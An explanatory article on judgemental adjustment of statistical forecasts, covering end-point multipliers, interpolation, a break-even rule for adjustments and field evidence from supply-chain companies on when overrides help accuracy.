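# Judgemental adjustment of statistical forecasts: setting an end-point and interpolating to it

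## The parts of an adjusted forecast

Judgemental adjustment means changing a statistical forecast by hand because the forecaster knows or believes something that the statistical method did not take into account. Companies that plan stock and production from computer-generated sales forecasts do this routinely, and economists do much the same with the output of their models. The forecast before any change is called the baseline forecast, and the change is called the adjustment, or override.

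Many adjustments concern a single period. A shop plans a promotion in June, so the planner raises the figure for June. When a forecast runs several years ahead, the forecaster may instead have a view about the final value. The trend's figure for year five may look far too high, for example, while the forecaster has no particular view of year two. Forecasters usually correct year five and then interpolate between today's known value and the corrected one.

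### Baseline, multiplier and path

Let h be the number of periods ahead, from 0 for today to H for the last period of the forecast. B(h) is the baseline forecast for period h. The end-point is the forecaster's judgement of the quantity's value at H, and the end-point multiplier, m, is that value divided by B(H). The adjustment lowers the forecast if m is below 1 and raises it if m is above 1.

Today's value needs no correction, so the multiplier has to travel from 1 today to m at the end. The values it takes on the way form the path, written m(h), with m(0) = 1 and m(H) = m. The adjusted forecast is then

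F(h) = B(h) × m(h)

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 today and its baseline grows 30% a year, to 130, 169, 220, 286 and, in year five, 371. The forecaster thinks the quantity will reach only 60% of the year-five baseline, so m = 0.6 and F(5) = 371 × 0.6 = 223. The adjusted forecast still more than doubles in five years, but it rises much less than the baseline. This judgement sets only the year-five value, so the forecaster needs a rule for years one to four, usually equal steps (linear interpolation) or equal percentage steps (geometric interpolation).

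The same belief has three equivalent statements: a final level of 223, a multiplier of 0.6, or average growth of 17.4% a year instead of 30%. Dividing the level by the baseline gives the multiplier. For a baseline that grows at a constant rate g, the implied average growth rate g′ follows from

1 + g′ = (1 + g) × m^(1/H)

In the example, the fifth root of 0.6 is 0.903, and 1.30 × 0.903 = 1.174. Other multipliers on the same baseline convert as follows.

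| Multiplier in year five | Level in year five | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 149 | 8.2% |
| 0.6 | 223 | 17.4% |
| 0.8 | 297 | 24.3% |
| 1.0 | 371 | 30.0% |
| 1.2 | 446 | 34.8% |

The conversion is useful because the same belief can seem reasonable in one form and odd in another. Someone who would hesitate to cut a forecast by 40% may find the resulting growth of 17% a year plausible.

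The three statements are no longer equivalent once the baseline changes. Suppose new data lower the baseline's growth to 25% a year, which puts year five at 305. Keeping the multiplier at 0.6 now gives a forecast of 183, while keeping the level at 223 implies a multiplier of 0.73. The forecaster should therefore write down whether the original belief was about the level (a market of a certain size, say) or about how far the trend overshoots.

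### A driver times a ratio

In the second form of the method the forecaster splits the quantity into two parts. The driver, D(h), is something easier to forecast, such as a population or a total budget. The ratio, r(h), is the share or rate that turns the driver into the quantity wanted:

F(h) = D(h) × r(h)

The forecaster now judges the ratio's value at H and interpolates from today's ratio to that value. For example, a district might have 200,000 households, of which 10% own an electric car, so 20,000 cars. If the number of households grows 1% a year, it will be about 210,200 in year five. A forecaster who judges that ownership will have risen to 25% by then forecasts about 52,550 cars.

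This is algebraically the same as the first form. A baseline that holds the ratio at 10% gives 21,020 cars in year five, and the judged ratio multiplies that baseline by 0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 2.5. But the forecaster now estimates the share of households that will own one, which must lie between zero and 100% and can be compared with other districts. Estimating the factor by which the trend is wrong offers no such limits or comparisons. In *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, a review of 47 empirical studies, Armstrong and Collopy (1998) include the choice between decomposing a series and forecasting it directly in the judgements a forecaster makes before running any statistical method.

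### Why forecasters adjust

The best reason to adjust a statistical forecast is information that the data lack. Researchers call this contextual information. In *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) uses the term for everything beyond the history of the series that helps to explain the past or project the future, such as promotional plans, data on competitors and macroeconomic forecasts. In *Against your better judgment*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked 120 mostly American forecasters which events had an important influence on their use of judgement. Promotions and advertising were the most common answer (51%), followed by price changes (46%), holidays (36%), insufficient inventories (33%) and changes in regulation (33%). Strikes were the least common of the named events (10%). Forecasters could have included some of these events, especially holidays,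 in a statistical model.

Expected limits on growth are a second reason to adjust a forecast. A constant growth rate implies growth without end, but factory capacity and market size are limited. A few respondents to the same survey volunteered capacity constraints and the health of the market as reasons for adjusting. The baseline in the running example nearly quadruples in five years. A forecaster who doubts that there will be enough customers or electricity for that has a reason to use a multiplier below 1, even without news of an event on a particular date.

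Forecasters may also need to adjust for breaks in the trend. Armstrong and Collopy note that if management decides to phase out a product by withdrawing its marketing, past sales are a poor guide, and people who know of the decision can improve on them. Their longer illustration is a bet that the economist Julian Simon made with the ecologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980. Simon bet that the real prices of five metals chosen by Ehrlich would not rise over ten years. Prices had been climbing, and Holt's exponential smoothing, which extends the latest level and trend, gave a steeply rising forecast for chromium. Better prospecting, cheaper extraction and possible substitutes gave reason to expect prices to fall, and Simon won on all five metals. This is only one bet, retold by people who knew the outcome, but it shows what sort of knowledge can justify overruling a trend.

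Forecasters sometimes make adjustments for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Önkal and Gönül interviewed and surveyed practitioners about their reasons, which De Baets, Gönül and Harvey (2020) list in *Forecasting*, a very large multi-author review. Practitioners cited intuition, exceptional events and inside information, but they also wanted to take responsibility for the forecast and control of the process, include their own expectations, and offset biases they suspected in the figures. The reviewers think these last reasons tend to harm accuracy. Senior managers also make changes. Of Fildes and Goodwin's respondents, 57% reported that senior managers changed their forecasts, and 29% that this happened without consultation.

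A subtler problem is that the "forecast" may really be a plan. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a firm that forecasts demand of 106 units but decides to stock 116, because running out costs more than overstocking. Yet 63% of their respondents said they adjusted the forecasts themselves to reflect the relative benefits of forecasting too high or too low. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which targets for product availability influenced forecasters' figures even when they were told to forecast the most likely demand and given incentives for accuracy. An end-point multiplier should reflect only what the forecaster believes will happen, with any safety margin added in a separate step.

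### How common adjustment is

Sroginis compared four surveys of forecasting practice: Sanders and Manrodt (2003), Fildes and Goodwin (2007), Weller and Crone (2012), and the 2015 survey that Fildes and Petropoulos describe in *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice*.

| Reported share of each method | Sanders and Manrodt | Fildes and Goodwin | Weller and Crone | Fildes and Petropoulos | Average, weighted by sample |
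|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 30% | 25% | 24% | 14% | 26% |
| Statistics alone | 29% | 25% | 32% | 30% | 28% |
| Average of the two | 41% with the row below | 17% | not given | 19% | 17% |
| Adjusted statistical forecast | 41% with the row above | 33% | 44% | 37% | 36% |
| Sample size | 240 | 149 | 59 | 42 | |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because the averages for the bottom two methods leave out the largest survey, which did not separate them. On these figures, adjusting a statistical forecast is the most common single method, at somewhat over a third. The apparent decline of judgement alone depends heavily on a sample of 42. Fildes and Goodwin also recruited nearly all their respondents at practitioner conferences, so their sample was not random, and they suspected that attendees follow good practice more closely than the rest of the profession.

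The share of statistical forecasts that staff adjust varies widely between companies. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based supply-chain companies and found that staff had adjusted 75% of them on average. The figure was 91% at a food manufacturer and about 8% at a retailer, but the retailer's four forecasters had to produce over 26,000 forecasts each week and could not have adjusted many more. In a 1994 survey of forecasters at 96 American corporations, which Armstrong and Collopy cite, about 45% said they always adjusted their statistical forecasts and 9% said they never did.

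Economic forecasters report similar habits. In 2023 the European Central Bank asked the professional forecasters it polls every quarter about their methods, and 41 institutions replied. According to the ECB's *Forecast processes and methodologies* (2024), an average of 60% of point forecasts across variables and horizons are model-based with judgement adjustments. Judgement also matters more at longer horizons, where forecasters would set a judged end-point.

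Software may be taking over some of the work of adjusting forecasts. Usually, a system issues baseline forecasts and planners revise them. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the revising to a language-model agent, which must support each change with evidence. It is still unclear whether overrides help. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which analysed about 147,000 forecasts, found typical improvements for only just over half of the products.

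### Adjusting, combining and unaided judgement

All three procedures use judgement, but the running example shows how they differ. In unaided judgement, there is no statistical forecast. The forecaster looks at the history, thinks about the market and forecasts 223. In combining, one person forecasts 223 without having seen the baseline, a statistical method gives 371, and a fixed rule merges the two. Equal weights give 297, the same as multiplying the baseline by 0.8. In adjusting, the forecaster sees 371 and decides it should be 223, which becomes the final forecast.

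So the same opinion about year five can produce forecasts 74 units apart, depending on the procedure. Combining always gives the trend some weight, whereas adjusting lets the forecaster decide how much it gets. The forecaster has also seen the baseline, and may stay too close to it or count news a second time when the data already reflect it. Armstrong and Collopy prefer methods that keep the judgement and the statistical forecast independent and fix their weights in advance. For adjustments, they suggest asking experts for the correction before showing them the forecast, though in 1998 they knew of no test of the idea. Experts can also judge the final level before seeing the forecast, because the multiplier can be calculated afterwards by dividing that level by the forecast.

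Australia's official tourism forecasts were adjusted by judgement in two stages. *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes how a unit at Tourism Australia produced model-based forecasts, a technical committee of researchers and economists revised them by consensus, and a second committee from industry and government revised them again.

The surveys separate adjusting from averaging less clearly. Fildes and Goodwin were surprised that respondents attributed nearly 18% of forecasts to averaging, because none of the four companies they studied closely produced independent judgemental forecasts to average. Some respondents may have been describing ordinary adjustment. Sroginis observed a further practice, which falls outside all three, at a British retailer. Planners there added a marker for a special event to the statistical model and let the software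 estimate the event's effect, so their judgement entered before the baseline existed.

### Measuring the error

Comparing an adjusted forecast with its baseline requires a measure of error. Here, the error is the forecast minus the actual value, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the statistical forecast is 600 units, the forecaster raises it to 650, and actual sales are 580. The baseline's error is +20 and the adjusted forecast's is +70.

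In two more months, the adjusted forecasts are 500 and 420, and sales are 540 and 400. The errors for the three months are +70, −40 and +20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | (70 + 40 + 20) ÷ 3 | 43.3 units |
| Mean absolute percentage error | (70/580 + 40/540 + 20/400) ÷ 3 | 8.2% |
| Bias | (70 − 40 + 20) ÷ 3 | +16.7 units |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, in the units of the data. Across many products it mostly reflects the high-volume ones, so companies often prefer the percentage version, which 44% of respondents to the Fildes and Goodwin survey used. Bias is the average error with the sign kept, so errors in opposite directions cancel out and a low bias doesn't show that forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who is 50 too high one month and 50 too low the next has a bias of zero but a mean absolute error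 of 50.

Percentage error is undefined when the actual value is zero, which happens with products that sell only occasionally. It also treats high and low forecasts unequally. If the quantity in the running example turns out to be 223, the unadjusted forecast of 371 is 66% too high. If it turns out to be 371, the adjusted forecast of 223 is only 40% too low, although the gap is 148 units both times. When a quantity cannot go negative, a forecast can be at most 100% too low but any percentage too high, so the measure can reward forecasting low. Software at two of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied divided by the forecast instead of the actual value, which meant a forecaster could improve the score by inflating the forecast.

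## Deciding whether to adjust: the record in companies

An adjustment can go in the right direction and still make a forecast worse by going too far. The limit is easy to derive. Let d be the deviation of the outcome from the baseline (actual minus baseline) and a the adjustment (adjusted forecast minus baseline). The baseline misses by |d| and the adjusted forecast by |d − a|, so the adjustment reduces the absolute error when

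|d − a| < |d|

Squaring both sides gives d² − 2ad + a² < d², or a² < 2ad, and dividing by a² leaves

d ÷ a > ½

An adjustment meets the break-even rule only if it has the right sign and the true deviation (d) is more than half the adjustment (a). If the sign is wrong, d ÷ a is negative and the condition fails.

Under this rule, a multiplier m improves accuracy if the outcome falls on the adjusted forecast's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is (1 + m)/2 times the baseline. With m = 0.6, the outcome must fall below 0.8 of the baseline. In the running example, the year-five baseline is 371, the adjusted forecast is 223 and the midpoint is 297. If the outcome is 280, the adjusted forecast misses by 57 and the baseline by 91. If it is 310, the adjusted forecast misses by 87 and the baseline by 61. In growth terms, cutting the forecast from 30% a year to 17.4% improves accuracy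 as long as actual growth averages less than 24.3%.

An adjustment can reduce the forecast error by at most its own size, and can increase it by the same amount. The cut from 371 to 223 reduces the error by the full 148 units if the outcome is 223 or lower, and increases it by 148 if the outcome is above 371. So a forecaster who picks the right direction a share p of the time, with adjustments of equal size, can reduce the average error by at most (2p − 1) times that size. With 60% of directions right, the maximum reduction is 20% of the adjustment, achieved only if none of the adjustments in the right direction overshoots.

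### Four supply-chain companies

The most detailed field test comes from the four British-based companies described earlier: makers of pharmaceuticals, food and household products, and a national retailer. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared the software's forecasts, before and after staff reviewed them, with actual sales and found that adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies. The team's working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), has fuller tables. It covers one-period-ahead forecasts, monthly at the manufacturers and weekly at the retailer, and leaves out products that sold fewer than ten units.

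The manufacturers' staff adjusted between 61% and 92% of these forecasts, and the retailer's staff between 8% and 14%. The retailer supplied more than four-fifths of the 66,068 forecasts, so staff adjusted only 19% overall. The table shows results for the forecasts that staff changed. Errors are absolute percentage errors, and the means exclude the most extreme 2%.

| | Number | Median size of change | Wrong direction | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after |
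|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 20% | 34% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 14% | 28% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 33% | 51% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 27% | 21% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy at both kinds of company and on both measures. Raising one at a manufacturer improved accuracy in the typical case but worsened it on average, because a minority of the increases went badly wrong. The retailer's increases had terrible results, but they are a poor test of skill because, as Fildes and Goodwin learned, its forecasters were often estimating the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than demand itself.

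The break-even rule helps explain the manufacturers' figures. The typical baseline that staff raised was about 10% below actual sales, so it needed an increase of about 11%. The median increase was 20%, close to the point, at twice the needed size, where an adjustment stops helping. The typical baseline that staff lowered was 14% above actual sales, so it needed a cut of about 12%, and the median cut was 14%. These medians come from separate distributions and need not describe any single product, but they suggest that staff judged the size of cuts well and the size of increases badly.

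A breakdown of the manufacturers' increases supports the same conclusion. About a third were in the right direction but too small, a third were too large and a third were in the wrong direction. On average, those that were too small reduced the error by 16 percentage points, those that were too large added 8 points, and those in the wrong direction added 44. The median increase that was too large changed the error very little. Promotions that raised sales a month later than planned do not seem to explain the wrong-direction increases, because 43% of the increases that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction, which is more than the usual share.

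Fildes and Goodwin put the manufacturers' overall gain from adjustment at 3.6 percentage points, and say it would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned increases and kept the cuts. This comparison overstates the benefit of the ban, because the 3.6 points are an average over all the forecasts staff adjusted, while the 20 points are an average over only those they lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the gain from allowing only cuts is about 9 points, which is still two and a half times what the companies achieved.

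### Other companies

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets applied one method of analysis to data from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, and cuts typically helped, especially large ones. Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the study, give improvements in accuracy ranging from 16.5% to 84.4%, apparently as shares of products. A company can therefore learn little about its own forecasters from an average of about half.

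The same authors found only weak evidence that planners were making good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues with little or no predictive value. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a summary for practitioners, mentions that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. Removing the planners' habitual bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them.

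Older studies of a single company were more favourable. Mathews and Diamantopoulos's *Managerial intervention in forecasting* (1986) found that managers' revisions made errors smaller and less variable and improved more forecasts than they damaged, though they may have increased bias. Their 1989 paper, *Judgemental revision of sales forecasts*, followed six quarterly rounds of forecasts and generally supported the practice. Their 1992 paper, *Judgemental revision of sales forecasts*, which covered some 900 products, seems less encouraging. It found that revised forecasts were at best as accurate as unrevised ones, and that the improvement was often marginal.

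That result is better than it sounds, because managers did not choose forecasts to revise at random. Feddersen (2024), reviewing this literature in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reports that managers at the company, a British healthcare firm, were good at spotting inaccurate forecasts. If revising the worst forecasts makes them as accurate as the rest, the revisions have improved accuracy. Comparing revised with unrevised forecasts misses this improvement, so the right comparison is between each revised forecast and its own baseline.

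Franses and Legerstee studied a pharmaceutical company where experts adjusted around 90% of the forecasts. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, 2015) summarises their findings that the experts gave their own judgement too much weight and that their forecasts were less accurate than the model's at various horizons. Too much weight makes the adjustments too large, so an expert may have useful knowledge about the direction of sales and still lose accuracy by adjusting past the break-even point.

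Studies disagree partly because they measure error differently. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, examined 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products at one of the manufacturers in the four-company study. Adjustments appeared to help when judged by the median percentage error, but to do harm when judged by the trimmed mean. They prefer to calculate the ratio of the mean absolute errors before and after adjustment for each product, and then take the geometric mean of these ratios. By that measure, adjustments helped on average.

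### Why larger adjustments do better

Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make a large adjustment only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Small adjustments are more often a cautious response to doubtful information, or a way of showing that somebody has looked at the forecast. The four-company data fit this account. Of the manufacturers' increases, 55% of the smaller half were in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger half. For cuts, the figures were 63% and 79%. By the (2p − 1) formula, the smaller increases could reduce forecast error by at most 10% of their size, and the larger ones by at most 48%.

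But these figures do not prove that the reasons were better, because Fildes and colleagues had no direct measure of how reliable the planners' information was. They used the size of the adjustment as a proxy.

Random variation would produce much the same pattern even if all the reasons were equally good. Suppose that sales are normally distributed around their expected level, with a standard deviation of 15% of the baseline. A planner knows exactly how much an event will raise expected sales, and raises the baseline forecast by that amount. If the event adds 3%, the adjustment improves the forecast only when sales exceed the baseline by more than 1.5%, which happens about 54% of the time. If the event adds 30%, sales have to exceed the baseline by more than 15%, which happens about 84% of the time.

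In an MIT thesis on 703 overrides at a sporting goods retailer, Jeffrey Baker (2018) measured size this way, dividing each override by the random variation in the product's sales. This ratio was one of three main predictors of success, along with the direction of the override and the accuracy of the baseline, since a good baseline is hard to improve. A classification model that used such measures was about 80% accurate at predicting whether an override would improve the forecast by a chosen amount.

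The evidence is less clear on whether small adjustments do harm or merely waste time. The 2009 article concluded that they often damaged accuracy. But when the team used held-out data to test a rule that cancelled the smaller half of all adjustments, the manufacturers' mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Many of the cancelled downward adjustments had been small but in the right direction. The time spent on small adjustments is a better argument against them. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

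Large adjustments are still risky. In the four companies, the upward bias grew with the size of the adjustment. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal describe a 2013 study by Trapero and others of a household products manufacturer, which found that large adjustments for promotions did serious damage. The planners had real information about the promotions but misjudged its value.

### Why cuts do better than increases

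The usual explanation is optimism bias, a tendency to expect good outcomes more often than they occur. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners cannot resist overestimating the effect of a promotion or a price cut, and that colleagues in sales and marketing encourage them. After upward adjustments, 66% of the manufacturers' forecasts and 83% of the retailer's were too high. After downward adjustments, the shares were 46% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from an unbiased forecaster.

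An experiment by Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal makes it doubtful that people are naturally optimistic about sales. Participants adjusted baseline forecasts for products with a forthcoming promotion, using statistics and written arguments like those planners receive. They consistently underestimated the effect of the promotions. They also relied on the size and timing of the previous promotion, which were irrelevant in this task.

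The experiment did not include the pressures that forecasters face in a company. Baker thinks the sporting goods retailer's staff made many of their increases because they wanted to meet financial targets, and that cuts did better because colleagues examined them more closely. The retailer in the four-company study was setting stock levels, and the pharmaceutical company preferred forecasts that were too high. These explanations fit the evidence better than temperament does, because they account for forecasts being optimistic in companies and cautious in the laboratory. However, no field study has separated the effects of company pressures from those of temperament.

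Some of the gap between cuts and increases arises because percentage errors penalise forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. With a baseline forecast of 100, a perfect cut to 50 removes an error of 100%, while a perfect increase to 150 removes an error of only 33%. The effect is probably large in the manufacturers' mean errors, which cuts reduced by 20 points and increases raised by 10, and smaller in the medians, which cuts reduced by 5 points and increases by 2.6. It does not affect the share of adjustments made in the wrong direction, which was also higher for increases.

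The choice of baselines cannot explain why cuts did better than increases in the typical case. Planners at the manufacturers did adjust the poorer baselines, which had a median error of just over 20%, against 13.6% for the forecasts they left alone. But the median error was almost the same for the baselines they raised (20.2%) and those they lowered (20.7%).

Because the baselines were poor, some of the staff's apparent insight may only have corrected for bad software. This can be checked against the naïve forecast, which repeats the last observed value. The retailer's staff reduced the mean error from 40.9% to 28.5% by lowering forecasts, but the naïve forecast would have achieved 24.5%. The manufacturers' staff reduced the mean error from 46.9% to 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for the naïve forecast. So the manufacturers' staff contributed something that the latest sales figure could not,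 whereas the retailer would have done better to replace its software.

### From next month to five years ahead

The break-even rule is arithmetic, so it holds at any horizon. The success rates may not, because almost all of these results concern the next month's or week's sales of single products, and none of the planners was setting an end-point and interpolating to it.

Random variation matters much less over five years, at least for a fast-growing quantity. Suppose a baseline grows 30% a year and the true rate is 24.3%. After one month the baseline is about 0.4% too high, which is too small to detect in ordinary sales data. After five years it is 25% too high. A forecaster who is right about growth is therefore more likely to pass the break-even point with a five-year forecast than with a one-month one. But being right about growth over five years is harder than knowing that a promotion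 starts in June.

Multi-year adjustments also draw on different information. Planners mostly adjusted for promotions, prices, weather and stock, while a multi-year adjustment usually concerns limits to growth or a break in the trend. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, consider judgement extremely valuable when disruptive change makes a model's fixed parameters obsolete. Such changes are more likely over five years than over one month, so there is a case for adjusting long forecasts more readily, although the company data cannot be used to test it.

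The advantage of downward adjustments over upward ones is the finding that transfers least to other fields. It probably reflects sales targets, the fear of running out of stock and the way percentage errors work, and a forecaster of road traffic or energy use may face pressures in the opposite direction. The fact that planners did well when they lowered sales forecasts does not support an end-point multiplier of 0.6.

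Long-range forecasters also have little chance to learn their own success rate, because a five-year forecast produces one result after five years. The manufacturers could have calculated theirs from thousands of cases, though none of the four companies reviewed why its adjustments had gone in the wrong direction. The field studies cover well over 100,000 forecasts, but these come from a small number of companies, whose results varied widely.

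The difference between knowing which way to adjust a forecast and knowing how far does seem to carry over. Staff at the manufacturers chose the right direction for about two-thirds of their increases. They still gained little or no accuracy on average across all their increases, because they overshot so often and those in the wrong direction added so much error. Someone who is sure that a trend will slow has likewise established only the direction of the adjustment, not its size.

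### Questions to answer before adjusting

Forecasters first need to settle what they know that the data do not contain. Feddersen retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a model predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that a particular person has just broken a leg should overrule the model, however good it is. Writing down the reason for an adjustment makes it possible to check later whether it was as good as the broken leg. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies that they observed did so effectively.

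If the baseline already reflects a piece of news, adjusting for it counts the same information twice. Suppose a product sells 100 units a month until a new customer raises sales to 120. The software uses exponential smoothing and moves its forecast halfway towards the latest figure each month, so after two months the baseline is 115. A planner who adds 20 for the new customer will forecast 135 and miss by 15, whereas the baseline alone would have missed by 5.

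More generally, if the baseline has absorbed a share s of an effect, the remaining deviation is (1 − s) times that effect. By the break-even rule, adding the full effect helps only if s is less than one half. The forecaster can estimate s by refitting the statistical method to data that stop just before the event. In the example, refitting gives a forecast of 100. The current baseline is 115, so it already includes 15 of the 20 units, and the right adjustment is 5.

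However, the baseline does not always reflect recent news. In the four-company data, adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales reduced the median error most, by 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 after a fall. Adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the events behind the successful adjustments were already affecting sales and continued to do so. The baselines evidently did not yet fully reflect those effects.

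Double counting can also happen within the adjustment. None of the four companies identified and quantified its sources of information separately, and the working paper warns that this can lead planners to count something twice or leave it out. A forecaster who lowers a five-year projection once for scarce electricity and again for building delays may be deducting twice for the same problem, if the scarcity is causing the delays.

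Sometimes the baseline needs replacing rather than adjusting. Some of the companies fitted their statistical methods to only six months of data because they believed, without testing it, that older trends no longer applied. A forecaster whose main objection is that the trend looks wrong should first try a longer history and compare the method's past errors with those of the naïve forecast, and only then look for a multiplier to correct the trend.

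It also helps to ask who would like the figure to be higher or lower, and whether equally strong news in the other direction would have led to an equally large adjustment. If it would not have, the difference probably comes from a target or a preference.

The last check is on the size of the adjustment. With m = 0.6, the forecaster should think it more likely than not that the year-five value will be below 297, which means average growth of less than 24.3% a year. Someone whose central estimate is 26% a year has a reason to adjust, but by less than m = 0.6 implies. Growth of 26% leads to 318 in year five, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.86.

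## Setting the end-point

In the running example, a forecaster who thinks 371 is too high for year five could choose 318, 280 or 223. A good way to choose is to write down the reason for departing from the trend and estimate its effect from past cases of the same kind. The forecaster then checks the estimate against physical and financial limits, and asks several other people to make the same judgement separately.

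### From a reason to a number

A good reason for an end-point includes a cause and a date. For example, "The grid can connect at most 40 new sites by year five" includes both, along with a number to work from. "Growth can't go on like this" is a weak reason because it includes neither a cause nor a date.

People make fewer needless adjustments when they have to give a reason. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, describe an experiment by Goodwin in which 48 people could adjust statistical sales forecasts for the next period. With no instructions, they adjusted 85% of the forecasts, and the median error was 10%. When they had to pick a reason from a list, they adjusted 35%, and the median error was 3.6%. The statistical forecasts alone had an error of 2.8%, so even the adjustments people gave a reason for did slight harm overall. The list probably helped mostly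 by stopping people from adjusting.

Writing down why the judgement might be wrong also helps. In a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered general-knowledge questions and estimated the probability that they were right. Giving a reason against their answer reduced their errors by 4%, while giving a reason for it made little difference. The gain is small and comes from a quiz, but the exercise takes only a minute. For a multiplier of 0.6, the reason against is whatever has kept growth at 30% so far.

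Past cases show how large such departures have been. In structured analogies, a method Armstrong and colleagues recommend, between five and 20 experts independently list similar situations, rate how similar each one is and report how it turned out. An administrator then builds the forecast from each expert's closest match. For an end-point, the useful outcome is a multiplier, the value reached divided by the value the trend had implied. Suppose five earlier cases of fast growth meeting a supply bottleneck gave multipliers of 0.45, 0.6, 0.7, 0.85 and 1.1. The median of 0.7 puts year five at 260, and makes a multiplier of 0.6 look plausible but rather low.

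The cases may cover different lengths of time. If growth keeps falling short of the trend at the same rate, a multiplier of 0.8 after three years becomes 0.8^(5/3), or 0.69, after five.

Flyvbjerg found that forecasts of first-year demand for 62 large rail projects were too high by a median of 96%. Actual demand was therefore typically about 1 ÷ 1.96, or 51%, of the forecast, so a planner with a similar forecast could start from a multiplier of 0.51. But planners may have inflated those forecasts to get projects approved. A statistical trend in passenger numbers is not inflated in this way, so the same multiplier would not suit it.

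The evidence for analogies is promising but limited. In Jørgensen's study of software projects, two teams that recalled details of similar projects made errors 82% smaller than those of five teams that estimated the total cost without doing so. Another study asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts, such as takeover battles. Using analogies reduced errors by 25% compared with guessing, and by 39% for experts who thought of at least two. Neither study involved extending a trend. A forecaster who expects growth to slow will also easily remember trends that slowed, and may choose only those. To avoid this, the forecaster should choose the cases before looking up their outcomes, and include some in which people expected a slowdown that never came.

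Sometimes earlier research has measured the effect. If a tax will raise a product's price by 20% and its price elasticity is −1.5, meaning that a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 1.5%, the multiplier is 1.2^(−1.5), or 0.76. Where no such estimate exists, Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, suggests describing the event to managers, asking them what percentage change in sales it will cause, and averaging their answers. Each manager needs less than a minute per series.

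Splitting a hard question into parts can also help. In three studies by MacGregor, people estimated unfamiliar and very uncertain quantities, such as the number of items the US Postal Service handles in a year, either directly or by estimating components and multiplying them. Multiplying component estimates reduced the median error by 36%, 50% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues expect little gain when people already know roughly the answer.

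### Asking several people

Combining independent judgements is useful because some of their errors cancel. Armstrong and colleagues cite seven studies in which combining the forecasts of between four and 79 experts reduced error by 12% compared with the typical expert's forecast. They recommend eight to twelve people with varied knowledge, and warn against collecting the forecasts in a meeting, where people may hold back opinions to avoid conflict. The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They give anonymous forecasts with reasons, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Delphi was more accurate than a single round of questions in 12 of 16 studies, and less accurate in two.

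For a growing quantity, the choice of average matters. Suppose five people estimate the value in year five as 150, 200, 220, 300 and 480. The mean is 270, the geometric mean 249 and the median 220. The answer of 480 accounts for most of the difference between these averages. When answers differ by multiples, as these do, the geometric mean or the median is usually a better summary than the mean.

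Averaging people's estimates does not remove an error they all make. If all five people underestimate how quickly growth compounds, the combined end-point will be too low, and their agreement may make it look more reliable than it is.

### Level, multiplier or growth rate

The three ways of stating an end-point are equivalent on paper, but they invite different mistakes.

People can judge a level without seeing the baseline, and compare it with things they know, such as a population or a budget. But when growth compounds, they may extend it in a straight line instead. In the running example, the quantity rose by 23 in the past year, from 77 to 100. Someone who adds 23 five times will reach 215, which is 58% of the baseline. This is close to the forecaster's 223, which came from thinking about customers and electricity, so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it came from knowledge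 of the market or from a straight line.

Asking for a growth rate avoids this mistake, because a spreadsheet does the compounding. But small differences in growth become large ones in the level. People like round numbers, and 15% a year leads to 201 in year five while 20% leads to 249. Changing the growth rate g by a small amount Δ changes the final level by a proportion of roughly

H × Δ ÷ (1 + g)

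so rounding does about twice as much damage over ten years as over five.

A multiplier fits directly into the formula and is easy to compare with past cases. However, people can't give a multiplier without knowing the baseline, and once they have seen the baseline, their estimates may stay too close to it.

A sensible order is to ask for the level first, convert it to a growth rate, and then ask whether the person believes that rate. If someone answers 223 but also expects growth of about 25% a year, one of the two answers has to change, because that growth would lead to 305. Discussing which one to change is often more informative than either number.

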